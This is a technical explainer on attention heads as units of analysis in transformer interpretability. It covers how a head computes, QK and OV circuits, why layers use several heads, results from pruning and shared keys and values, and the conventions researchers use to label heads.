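# Attention heads as a unit of analysis in mechanistic interpretability, and how to name and locate them

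## What an attention head computes, and why it can be studied on its own

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, and attention heads are the parts of it that carry information from one word of a text to another. To continue the phrase "Paris is the capital of" with "France", a model needs information about "Paris", which the last word, "of", doesn't contain. Attention heads have to bring that information forward to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs together. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers have long used for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

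Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, often uses the single attention head as its unit of analysis. Papers refer to a head by a label such as L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero) and give some heads role names, such as "induction head", for what they appear to do. The justification for treating heads as units is partly mathematical, following from the design of the transformer, and partly empirical, which researchers have to establish for each head. The mathematics comes first because it defines which part of the model an experiment on a head is testing.

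### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of d_model numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). At each token position, this vector is the starting value of a running sum, to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

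Each layer of the network has two blocks, an attention layer and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary feed-forward network). The attention layer reads the stream and adds its result to it, and the MLP layer then does the same with the updated stream. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which a further step turns into probabilities for the next token.

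Because every block only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. However, transformers rescale the residual vector before each block uses it (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues show that the rest of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one variable factor per position. The sum is therefore exact if those factors are held fixed at their values for the given text.

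### One head, step by step

A head has four matrices of its own: query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V), which shrink a residual vector from d_model numbers to d_head numbers, and an output matrix (W_O), which expands the result back to d_model. In GPT-2 small d_head is 64. With the residual vectors of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix X, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the head as:

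```
A      = softmax( (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ / √d_head + M )
output = A (X W_V) W_O
```

Here A is the attention pattern, the table of weights for how much each position draws from itself and from each earlier position, and M is a mask that blocks later positions. For example, suppose a text has three tokens, the residual stream has width 4, and an attention layer has two heads of width 2. Suppose also that the matrices of head 0 map a residual vector (a, b, c, d) to the query (2a, d), the key (a, b) and the value (b, c), and that those of head 1 map it to the query (2a, 2b), the key (c, b − a) and the value (a, c). These numbers are arbitrary, but in a real model they are set by training.

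| Position | Residual vector | Head 0: query, key, value | Head 1: query, key, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 2), (0, 0), (1, 0) |

In head 0, the query at position 2 is (2, 1), and its dot products with the three keys are 2, 1 and 3. The head divides these scores by √d_head, here √2, which gives 1.41, 0.71 and 2.12. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, added this division because dot products grow with the width of the vectors. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so at width 64 a typical score would be about 8 in size. Vaswani et al. suspected that scores this large push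 the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows training.

The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For position 2 in head 0, the weights are 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576.

For earlier positions the causal mask matters. A model that predicts the next token must not draw on tokens that come later, so the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. Without it, position 0 in head 0 would score position 2 just as highly as itself. The complete attention patterns are:

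| Attending from | Head 0: weights on positions 0, 1, 2 | Head 1: weights on positions 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Position 1 | 0.500, 0.500, 0 | 0.056, 0.944, 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.284, 0.140, 0.576 | 0.053, 0.894, 0.053 |

The two heads produce different attention patterns from the same residual vectors. At position 2, head 0 attends mostly to position 2 itself, while head 1 attends mostly to position 1.

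Each head then computes a weighted sum of its value vectors. For position 2, head 0 computes 0.284 × (0, 1) + 0.140 × (1, 1) + 0.576 × (1, 0) = (0.716, 0.424), and the same step in head 1 gives (0.106, 0.947). Each head's output matrix expands its result from two numbers to four. If the output matrix of head 0 has the rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0), head 0 writes 0.716 times the first row plus 0.424 times the second, which is (0.716, 0.424, 0, 0.716). If the output matrix of head 1 has the rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), head 1 writes (0, 0.947, 0.106, 0.947).

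### Concatenating and adding come to the same thing

Vaswani and colleagues describe this last step differently, and most code implements it their way. They join the result vectors of all the heads end to end and multiply the combined vector by a single large output matrix. In this form, it is not obvious that an individual head has its own output, because the matrix appears to mix the heads' results together.

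The toy numbers show that it does not. Joined end to end, the two result vectors at position 2 are (0.716, 0.424, 0.106, 0.947). The large output matrix has as its four rows the two rows of head 0 followed by the two rows of head 1:

```
1  0  0  1     head 0
0  1  0  0     head 0
0  0  1  0     head 1
0  1  0  1     head 1
```

Multiplying gives (0.716, 1.371, 0.106, 1.663). Adding the two heads' separate outputs, (0.716, 0.424, 0, 0.716) + (0, 0.947, 0.106, 0.947), gives the same vector. The residual stream at position 2 then becomes (1.716, 2.371, 0.106, 2.663).

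This works for any number of heads, because each number in the joined vector multiplies only its own row of the output matrix, and each head has its own block of rows. Elhage and colleagues base their account on this identity, and note that programmers prefer the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. If a model adds a bias vector after the output matrix, only that vector belongs to the layer rather than to any one head.

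### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices of a head do their work in pairs. Queries and keys matter only through their dot products, so the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. Value and output matrices likewise act one after the other with nothing but a weighted average between them, and their product W_V W_O is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so in their paper the same map appears as W_O W_V.)

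In the toy layer, the QK circuit of head 0 gives a pair of positions the score 2aa′ + db′, where a and d come from the attending position and a′ and b′ from the position it might attend to. Written as a 4 by 4 matrix, this circuit has two nonzero entries. The OV circuit of head 0 maps a residual vector (a, b, c, d) to (b, c, 0, b). Applying that map to the three residual vectors and averaging the results with the weights 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576 again gives (0.716, 0.424, 0, 0.716), without computing any value vectors.

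The two circuits have separate roles. Once the attention weights are known, the token that attends has no further influence on what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and forcing the model to use those patterns on the second. If the model has no MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the remaining difficulty in understanding such a model comes from the softmax and the QK circuits that feed it.

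Both circuits are large matrices of low rank. In GPT-2 small each is 768 by 768, but each is a product that passes through a space of 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. This means that it responds to at most 64 independent directions of its input. A head in GPT-2 small can thus read at most 64 of the 768 directions at the token it attends to, and can write into a space of at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can therefore write into entirely separate parts of the residual stream without interfering with one another. In the toy layer the limit is two, and the OV circuit of head 0 does not respond to a or d.

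GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream at the start. Zhang and colleagues note that modern models typically use rotary position embeddings instead, which rotate the query and key vectors inside the head by an angle that depends on position. This complicates the QK circuit but doesn't affect the OV circuit. The attention score now depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their residual vectors, so there is one QK matrix for each distance, each still of rank at most d_head.

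### Composition between heads

Heads in the same layer cannot use one another's outputs, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output, and Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways. In query composition (Q-composition), the later head uses that output to compute its queries. In key composition (K-composition), it uses the output to compute its keys. In value composition (V-composition), it uses the output to compute its values, so it passes on information that the earlier head had already moved.

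*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads, describes a case of key composition in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended strongly to the word "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia, which the word alone did not explain. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and written information about Zambia into the residual stream there, and the later head's keys drew on that information.

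Value composition matters for the choice of unit because two heads linked in this way behave much as one head would. They have a joint attention pattern, the product of their patterns, and a joint OV circuit, the product of their OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 actual heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, any of which could in principle form a virtual head. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head in the same way, because they act through the later head's softmax.

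### The architectural case for the head

One reason to treat the head as a unit is that the network's architecture already defines its boundary, so researchers don't have to choose it or fit it to data. Each head applies its own softmax to its own scores and adds its own term to the residual stream, and the layer only sums the heads' results.

The softmax fixes the boundary between heads. In the toy layer, exchanging the second query and key coordinates of the two heads would change the scores of head 0 at position 2 from 2, 1 and 3 to 0, 2 and 2. This would change the head's attention pattern and what the layer computes. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested all 40,320 orders of the eight internal coordinates in a layer with two heads of width four, with each coordinate keeping its query, key, value and output weights. Exactly 1,152 orders left the layer's output unchanged to within a billionth,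 and these were the orders that keep each head's four coordinates together. There are 24 orders within each head and two orders of the heads themselves, which gives 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the QK and OV circuits of an attention layer's heads characterise the layer, up to the order of the heads, under conditions that include every head having a different QK circuit. That condition matters because, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out, one can rewrite any head as two heads with the same QK circuit, one with, for example, 30% of the OV circuit and the other with 70%. Two heads with identical patterns have no definite boundary between them, because one can move any part of the OV circuit from one to the other without changing their sum. Elhage and colleagues mention that models sometimes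 do use an additional head for the same pattern. The theorem also compares layers over all possible inputs, but ordinary text covers only some of those, and two heads that differ in theory may be nearly interchangeable on it.

Inside the head, by contrast, the architecture fixes no coordinates. If the value matrix of head 0 produced (b, b + c) instead of (b, c), and the first row of its output matrix were (1, −1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 0, 1), the result vector at position 2 would become (0.716, 1.140), but the head would still write (0.716, 0.424, 0, 0.716). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the general rule. For any invertible matrix g of size d_head, replacing W_V with W_V g⁻¹ and W_O with g W_O leaves the head's output unchanged, and g can differ between heads. Rotations are a special case. Queries and keys allow a corresponding change, though *Scaling Linear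 Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary position embeddings restrict it.

So there is no reason to expect the seventeenth number in a head's value vector to mean anything by itself. A head's only nonlinear step acts on the attention scores, which stay the same when the head's internal coordinates change. Ferrando and colleagues explain that individual MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output.

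The same freedom makes some measurements misleading. Multiplying a head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves the head's computation unchanged, but any statistic based on the size of the value matrix alone will differ tenfold. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes more generally that a number computed from one of the four matrices describes one arbitrary way of writing the head's weights. The QK and OV products do not have this problem. The paper also covers grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Rescaling the shared keys means changing every query in the group to match, so these heads' weights are less independent. Each head still has its own queries, softmax and block of the output matrix.

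This shows that a head is a separate computation, but not that it has a single function. Heads can be separated because their outputs are added together, but later layers receive only the sum, so training optimises the sum without favouring any particular division among the heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tested this on transformers trained on artificial sequences that require several independent computations, known in advance. Some heads specialised in one computation, but others combined to carry out a single computation or contributed to several at once.

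A single head can also do more than one job. Luger and colleagues observe that an MLP neuron writes along only one direction, whereas a head can write unrelated things along different directions that later layers can tell apart. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* interprets its theorem as showing that each head "plays its own unique role", which is fair if it means that no other set of weights would do the same thing, but too strong if it means that a person could name the role. There is also some evidence against each head having a separate role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's attention weights into learned components without regard to head boundaries, and most of the query and key components had weight in every head of the layer, though the paper counts this as only weak evidence that they compute across heads. Luger and colleagues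 study individual heads as a "stand-in" for better units that nobody yet knows how to extract.

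## Why attention is split into several heads

Attention does not require more than one head per layer. A layer could have a single head as wide as the residual stream, with one attention pattern and a full-rank OV circuit. Designers choose several narrower heads and fix the number before training. Their reasons affect what researchers can expect to find in a head, because the number of heads need not match the number of separate computations the layer has to do.

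### The averaging argument

Vaswani and colleagues argue that several heads let a model attend to information "from different representation subspaces at different positions", whereas with one head "averaging inhibits this". This happens because a head's output is always a weighted average of what it would produce if it attended to each token alone.

Suppose the residual stream at a position after "Ann paid Bob" must encode who paid whom. Let the value vector for "Ann" be (1, 0) and the one for "Bob" be (0, 1). A head that attends equally to the two names returns 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and it returns the same vector after "Bob paid Ann". With two heads, one can attend to the payer and write the name along the first two of four directions in the residual stream, while the other attends to the recipient and writes along the last two. Together they write (1, 0, 0, 1) after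 "Ann paid Bob" and (0, 1, 1, 0) after "Bob paid Ann", so later layers receive different vectors for the two texts.

A single head can work around this, but only awkwardly. It could put 0.7 of its weight on the payer and 0.3 on the recipient, but later layers would have to work out each name's role from the size of its component. Earlier layers could also add a "payer" or "recipient" vector to each name, but this alone doesn't help a head that attends equally to both. The OV circuit is linear, so the average of "Ann" + "payer" and "Bob" + "recipient" equals the average of "Bob" + "payer" and "Ann" + "recipient". In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) call this kind of ambiguity the binding problem. An earlier layer can avoid it by combining name and role into a single direction, such as one for "Ann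 as payer".

### What several heads cost

Splitting a layer into heads adds no parameters, because designers make each head narrower as they add more. A head's four matrices contain d_model × d_head numbers each. With h heads and d_head = d_model/h, the layer has 4 × h × d_model × (d_model/h) = 4 × d_model² parameters, whatever h is. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, where d_model is 512, a layer has 1,048,576 parameters with either one head of width 512 or eight heads of width 64.

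The amount of computation also stays about the same. For a text of n tokens, each head needs about n² × d_head multiplications for its scores and as many again for its weighted sums, so h heads together need about 2 × n² × d_model. Only the number of attention weights grows with h, and the softmax takes far less work per weight than the multiplications do.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) point out in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that h full-width heads would be strictly more expressive than one, but would require h times as many parameters. The usual convention keeps the number of parameters fixed, so adding heads produces more attention patterns, each from a lower-rank QK circuit.

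Vaswani and colleagues tested this trade-off on English-to-German translation, varying only the number of heads and their width while holding computation constant. BLEU measures a machine translation's overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better.

| Heads per layer | Width of each head | Perplexity | BLEU |
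|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

The model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best, a larger drop than the 0.5 from using four layers instead of six. Four heads recovered most of that loss, and the model with 32 heads scored 0.4 below the best. Each setting has only one score and no measure of variation, so the smaller gaps may be noise. But the perplexities show the same pattern, with the best values at intermediate numbers of heads.

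### How narrow a head can be

The drop in quality with 32 heads suggests that a head can be too narrow. In a separate test, Vaswani and colleagues kept eight heads and narrowed only their queries and keys. BLEU fell from 25.8 with 64 dimensions per head to 25.4 with 32 and 25.1 with 16.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) explains how a head's width can limit the attention patterns it produces. For a text of n tokens, a head computes an n by n table of scores from n queries and n keys of d_head numbers each. The paper proves that if d_head is at least n and the tokens' residual vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any attention pattern with positive weights on that text, because its query and key matrices can give each token whatever query and key the pattern requires. This is not guaranteed when d_head is smaller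 than n, because the table then has rank at most d_head and its entries can't all vary independently.

Their counterexample has two tokens and a width of one, with residual vectors 1 and 0. It has no causal mask, so either token can attend to the other. The token whose residual vector is 0 has a query of 0 for any query matrix, so it scores both tokens 0 and divides its attention equally between them. No choice of weights can make it attend 75% to one token and 25% to the other.

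Even a narrow head can pick out any single token, given suitable keys. For example, a head of width two is enough to place the keys at different points on a circle. A query that points towards one key then gives that token the highest score, and a long enough query gives it almost all the weight. Narrow heads are less able to produce exact mixtures of several tokens or to separate tokens whose keys lie close together.

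As a remedy, Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose giving every head as many dimensions as the text has tokens, however many heads there are. They compared this with the convention in BERT-large, a 24-layer Google model that reads whole passages, and did most of the pre-training on 128-token texts. SQuAD tests question answering, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| d_model | Heads × width | Parameters | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
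|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 × 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 × 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 × 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 12 × 128 | 193M | 90.25 | 84.2 |
| 512 | 16 × 128 | 218M | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 × 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

Under the usual convention, scores fell slightly once heads became narrower than 128. At a fixed width of 128, scores mostly rose as heads were added, but the parameter count nearly doubled, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads. The model with 32 wide heads is better evidence for the remedy, because it matched BERT-large with half the d_model and slightly fewer parameters.

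Other results in the same paper suggest that text length is not a sharp threshold for head width. A model with eight heads of width 256, also with 218 million parameters, scored 90.33 and 83.9, about the same as the model with 16 heads of width 128. In a language-modelling test on texts of up to 256 tokens, a model with heads of width 32 beat a model of the usual design with twice the d_model, although the theorem would require a width of 256.

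Current models process texts far too long for the remedy. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, therefore tested the more modest change of using fewer, wider heads at a fixed total width. They trained models of 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters with head widths of 128, 256 and 512 in the layers that attend to the whole text. They scored the models at text lengths of 4,000 to 262,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark that mostly requires finding information in long texts.

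As heads widened, the smaller models' average scores rose from 31.3 to 35.5 to 41.2 out of 100. Each average covers three runs, with standard deviations between 3.6 and 7.8. The larger models scored 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9, but with only one run each. Training loss and scores on short tasks barely changed, so the benefit of wide heads might not show up in an ordinary loss curve.

Tokui and colleagues also widened queries and keys separately from values. With eight heads, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 37.8 with wide queries and keys and 31.3 with wide values. This fits the low-rank argument, which concerns where a head can attend. However, the advantage did not come mainly from further training of the attention weights. When they froze those weights during long-text training, the model still gained 7.4 points over the pretrained model at width 512, compared with none at width 128.

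They classified a head as a retrieval head if it passed a threshold on a standard score for finding the required fact in a long text. In the 0.6-billion-parameter models, the number of retrieval heads hardly depended on the total number of heads. The models had on average 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3 retrieval heads at the three widths, although the total fell fourfold.

### Different information or different positions

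The 2017 rationale claims that heads attend to different positions and read different subspaces. The previous section showed that a head in GPT-2 small can read at most 64 of 768 directions. This limit may support the claim about subspaces less than it seems to, because 64 directions could be enough to recover nearly all the information in a residual vector if that information is spread redundantly over many directions.

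Schlag and colleagues found this in transformers with a d_model of 512 and eight heads per layer, trained on mathematics problems. They took states from the last encoder layer for 100 random samples, and the 64-number value vector that each head computed from each state. They then fitted a linear map (with a constant term) to reconstruct all 512 numbers in a state from one head's 64. For the ordinary transformer, the mean squared error averaged about 0.009 across heads. Layer normalisation scales these states so that a squared component averages about 1. If the error is per component, the reconstruction therefore lost about 1% of the variation.

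The experiment was small, and the paper describes no test on held-out states. If the 100 samples are 100 vectors, a linear map from 64 numbers would account for about 65% of the variation even in random data. That is far below 99%, so overfitting alone can't explain the result. Such a map can only produce states in a 64-dimensional set, so the real states must have lain close to one. The states of a language model trained on varied text may fit this description less well than those of a model trained only on mathematics problems.

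The finding weakens the claim about subspaces but not the claim about positions. Two heads could have nearly the same information available at every token and still attend to different positions and write in different directions. The finding also means that researchers can't infer a head's function from what its value vectors contain, since later layers may use only a small part of that information.

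### One head against many in theory

One head is enough in principle. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that a single head with a linear layer can approximate n ReLU-like functions, the building blocks of ordinary neural networks, with an error of order 1/n. With H heads, the error falls to order 1/(nH). The practical question is how much worse a model performs with too few heads.

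Some tasks are much harder with a single head. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, use the example of adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Two heads can find one number each, but a single head has to fit both into one average, and the MLP layer then has to separate them.

They prove a general version for one-layer transformers and tasks that combine D such features. With D heads, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows as a power of 1/ε that doesn't depend on the length of the input. With s heads, fewer than D, it grows at least as (1/ε)^k, where T is the input length, n is the width of each head and

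```
k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1
```

For two features and one head of width 2, k is 6.5 at an input length of 128, so halving the error multiplies the lower bound by about 90. At a length of 256, k is 14.5 and the factor is about 23,000. The bound does not apply to a single head whose width grows in proportion to the input length, because that head can pass the entire input to the MLP layer.

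Yu and colleagues checked this on an artificial task with four features. With up to three heads, errors rose with input length, but with four heads they mostly stopped rising. Their main experiments fixed the width of each head, so models with more heads were also larger, but a repeat at nearly constant total width showed a similar trend. They saw comparable changes near 12 heads in text retrieval and near 10 in image classification, but they inferred the number of features in those tasks from where the curves changed, so these results support the theory less directly.

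In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) obtain exact head counts for a simpler model with one attention layer and no MLP layer. The model takes a string of bits and classifies it as yes or no by comparing a weighted sum of its final output with a threshold. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived most of the theorems from a detailed prompt, and the team had all of them checked in the proof system Lean.

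In this model, each head contributes a fraction (A·x + b)/(C·x + d) to the final score, where x is the list of bits. The denominator is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores, so it is always positive. With one head, the answer is yes when the fraction exceeds some threshold τ. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives (A − τC)·x + b − τd > 0, which is a weighted vote of the bits, so one head can compute only the functions that a weighted vote can.

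Parity, or whether the number of ones is odd, is not such a function even for two bits. Two heads can compute it. If s is the number of ones, the score

```
−1 − 3.75/(s + 1) + 8.75/(s + 2)
```

is about −0.38, 0.04 and −0.06 for s = 0, 1 and 2, so it is positive only when exactly one bit is one. Each fraction is the contribution of one head, and neither head could compute parity alone. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that parity of n bits needs exactly n heads. Their question came from a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which parity was hard to read from any one head's output but easy to read from the combined outputs. A researcher looking for a "parity head" in such a model would not find one, although the layer makes parity available.

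A model with several heads can also subtract one head's average from another's, which a single head cannot do. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies one-layer attention models that learn to predict a number from worked examples in the prompt. Models trained with two or more heads developed positive and negative heads that worked together, and they made better predictions than models with a single head.

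Other results favour wider heads. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) describes a function that one full-rank head can represent for texts of any length. Low-rank heads can't approximate it, even for short texts, unless their number grows exponentially with the embedding dimension. Adding layers removes this difficulty for short texts, which is a reason to be cautious about all these one-layer theorems.

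Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, argues that several heads help even when averaging is not a problem because each query has only one correct target. He asks how many fixed relations between tokens a layer can store for a given total key width. A model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and relations that share a head interfere with one another. Dividing the same total width among more heads leaves fewer relations in each and reduces the interference. In his main model, the best number of heads grows in proportion to the number of tokens divided by d_model. The advantage of several heads persisted in a one-layer transformer with GPT-2's embeddings.

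Tokui and colleagues found that fewer, wider heads retrieve better, which seems to conflict with Adler's result, but the two studied different tasks. Adler counts how many learned relations a layer can store, while Tokui and colleagues tested whether a model can find a fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens. None of the results here gives a number of heads that suits every task, so a language model has to perform many tasks with a number of heads that suits few of them.

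### How many heads a trained model uses

Michel and colleagues studied the effect of removing heads from trained models. They used a large translation transformer, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Each has six layers, with 16 heads per attention layer. They set the output of one encoder head at a time to zero, which changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those removals raised it. The full model scored 36.05, and single removals changed this by between −0.53 and +0.24.

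They then cut layers down to their best head. Most of these cuts had little effect on performance, but cutting the last encoder-decoder attention layer, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence, lowered the BLEU score by 13.56. When they chose the best head on one test set and measured the loss on another, cutting that layer lowered the score by 18.89. In a 12-layer BERT model trained for MNLI, cutting a layer to one head did not significantly reduce performance for any layer.

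Removing heads across the whole model was more damaging. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output, then removed them starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell sharply. On simpler tasks, BERT could lose up to 60%. A head that looks redundant when removed alone may therefore matter once others are gone, and the number of redundant heads depends on the task. Elena Voita and colleagues made a similar observation about translation models in the same year.

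In this study's translation models, encoder-decoder attention depended most on having many heads, while both kinds of self-attention still gave reasonable translations with 20% of theirs. GPT-style models such as GPT-2 have only self-attention, which must move all the information between tokens, so neither result carries over to them directly.

Some heads become more important than others during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a smaller translation model after each pass through the training data. After one or two passes, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score.

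Michel (2020), in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a blog post about this work, concludes that many heads help during training but that many are redundant afterwards. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Vaswani and colleagues' one-head model had all of a normal layer's parameters in one wide head, while a layer cut to one of its 16 heads keeps a sixteenth of them. Michel and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would train a model from the start with only as many heads as survive pruning, at the same width, and compare it with the pruned model. Adler instead reads the redundancy as a sign that trained layers have more capacity than they need, and suggests that copies of an important relation in several heads may reduce noise.

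### Sharing keys and values

Most of these results assume that every head has its own keys and values, but many recent models don't give each head its own, in order to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and it reads the whole cache for each new token. It doesn't have to store queries, because it uses each one only once. *Sigma* (2025) identifies memory, rather than computation, as the main limit on the speed of generation.

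Multi-query attention reduces the cache by giving all heads in a layer the same keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which heads share them only within groups. The 2026 survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* lists Llama 3, Mistral and the largest Llama 2 model among those that use it.

Sharing keys and values among query heads saves a lot of memory on long texts. The 3-billion-parameter model that Tokui and colleagues trained with heads of width 128 has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values. For a text of 262,144 tokens, each layer that attends to the whole text stores 2 × 8 × 128 × 262,144 numbers, or about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. If every query head had its own keys and values, the layer would need about 4.3 gigabytes.

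*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) compares ways of reducing the cache to a quarter on four tests of reading long documents:

| Test | 32 full heads | 32 query heads, 8 shared sets | 8 full heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| HotpotQA | 27.52 | 31.94 | 23.89 |
| Qasper | 21.29 | 19.49 | 20.92 |
| TriviaQA | 56.32 | 44.97 | 35.21 |
| NarrativeQA | 11.14 | 9.93 | 12.04 |
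| Average | 29.07 | 26.58 | 23.02 |

On average, sharing lowered the score by about 2.5 points, and keeping only eight full heads lowered it by about 6. The results varied a lot between benchmarks. Sharing improved the HotpotQA score, and most of the average loss came from TriviaQA. Still, the averages suggest that much of the benefit of many heads comes from having many different queries, even when several of them are compared with the same keys.

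Keys and values don't contribute equally to performance. *Sigma* found that reducing the number of value heads usually harmed performance more than reducing the number of key heads. It attributes this to the sparsity of attention patterns, which a model can approximate well with fewer key parameters. For width, however, Tokui and colleagues found that widening queries and keys improved long-text retrieval more than widening values did.

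Some model families, such as Llama 3, also keep the number of shared sets of keys and values constant as their models grow (*Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, 2025). If a larger model has more query heads, more of them share each set. Heads in the same group apply the same value matrix to the same tokens, so they can differ only in where they attend and in their output matrices.

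## How heads are named and located

To repeat an experiment on a head, a researcher has to find the same head in the same model. Labels such as L10H7 are meant to identify it, but papers write them in different ways, and some count from zero and others from one. A label also doesn't show where the head's weights are stored, which depends on the model and the software library.

### Written forms

Papers write a head's layer and number in different ways. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), which studies GPT-2 small, uses the form L10H7. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023), an influential study of the same model, writes that head as 10.7. Elhage and colleagues use a colon, as in 1:8, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) uses a hyphen,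 as in 8-10. Some software for tracing connections between parts of a model uses a10.h7, where the "a" distinguishes attention heads from MLP layers such as m10. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of heads with known functions, writes the layer as a subscript and the head as a superscript.

| Written form | Used by | Counts from | Equivalent, from zero |
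|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Yamagiwa and colleagues | zero | L10H7 |
| 10.7 | Wang and colleagues | zero | L10H7 |
| a10.h7 | software for tracing connections | zero | L10H7 |
| 1:8 | Elhage and colleagues | zero for the layer | L1H8, if heads also count from zero |
| 8-10 | Clark and colleagues | unclear from the labels | L8H10 or L7H9 |
| layer 6, head 16 | Michel and colleagues | one | L5H15 |
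| layer ℓ, head h, as indices | Zheng and colleagues | one | L(ℓ − 1)H(h − 1) |

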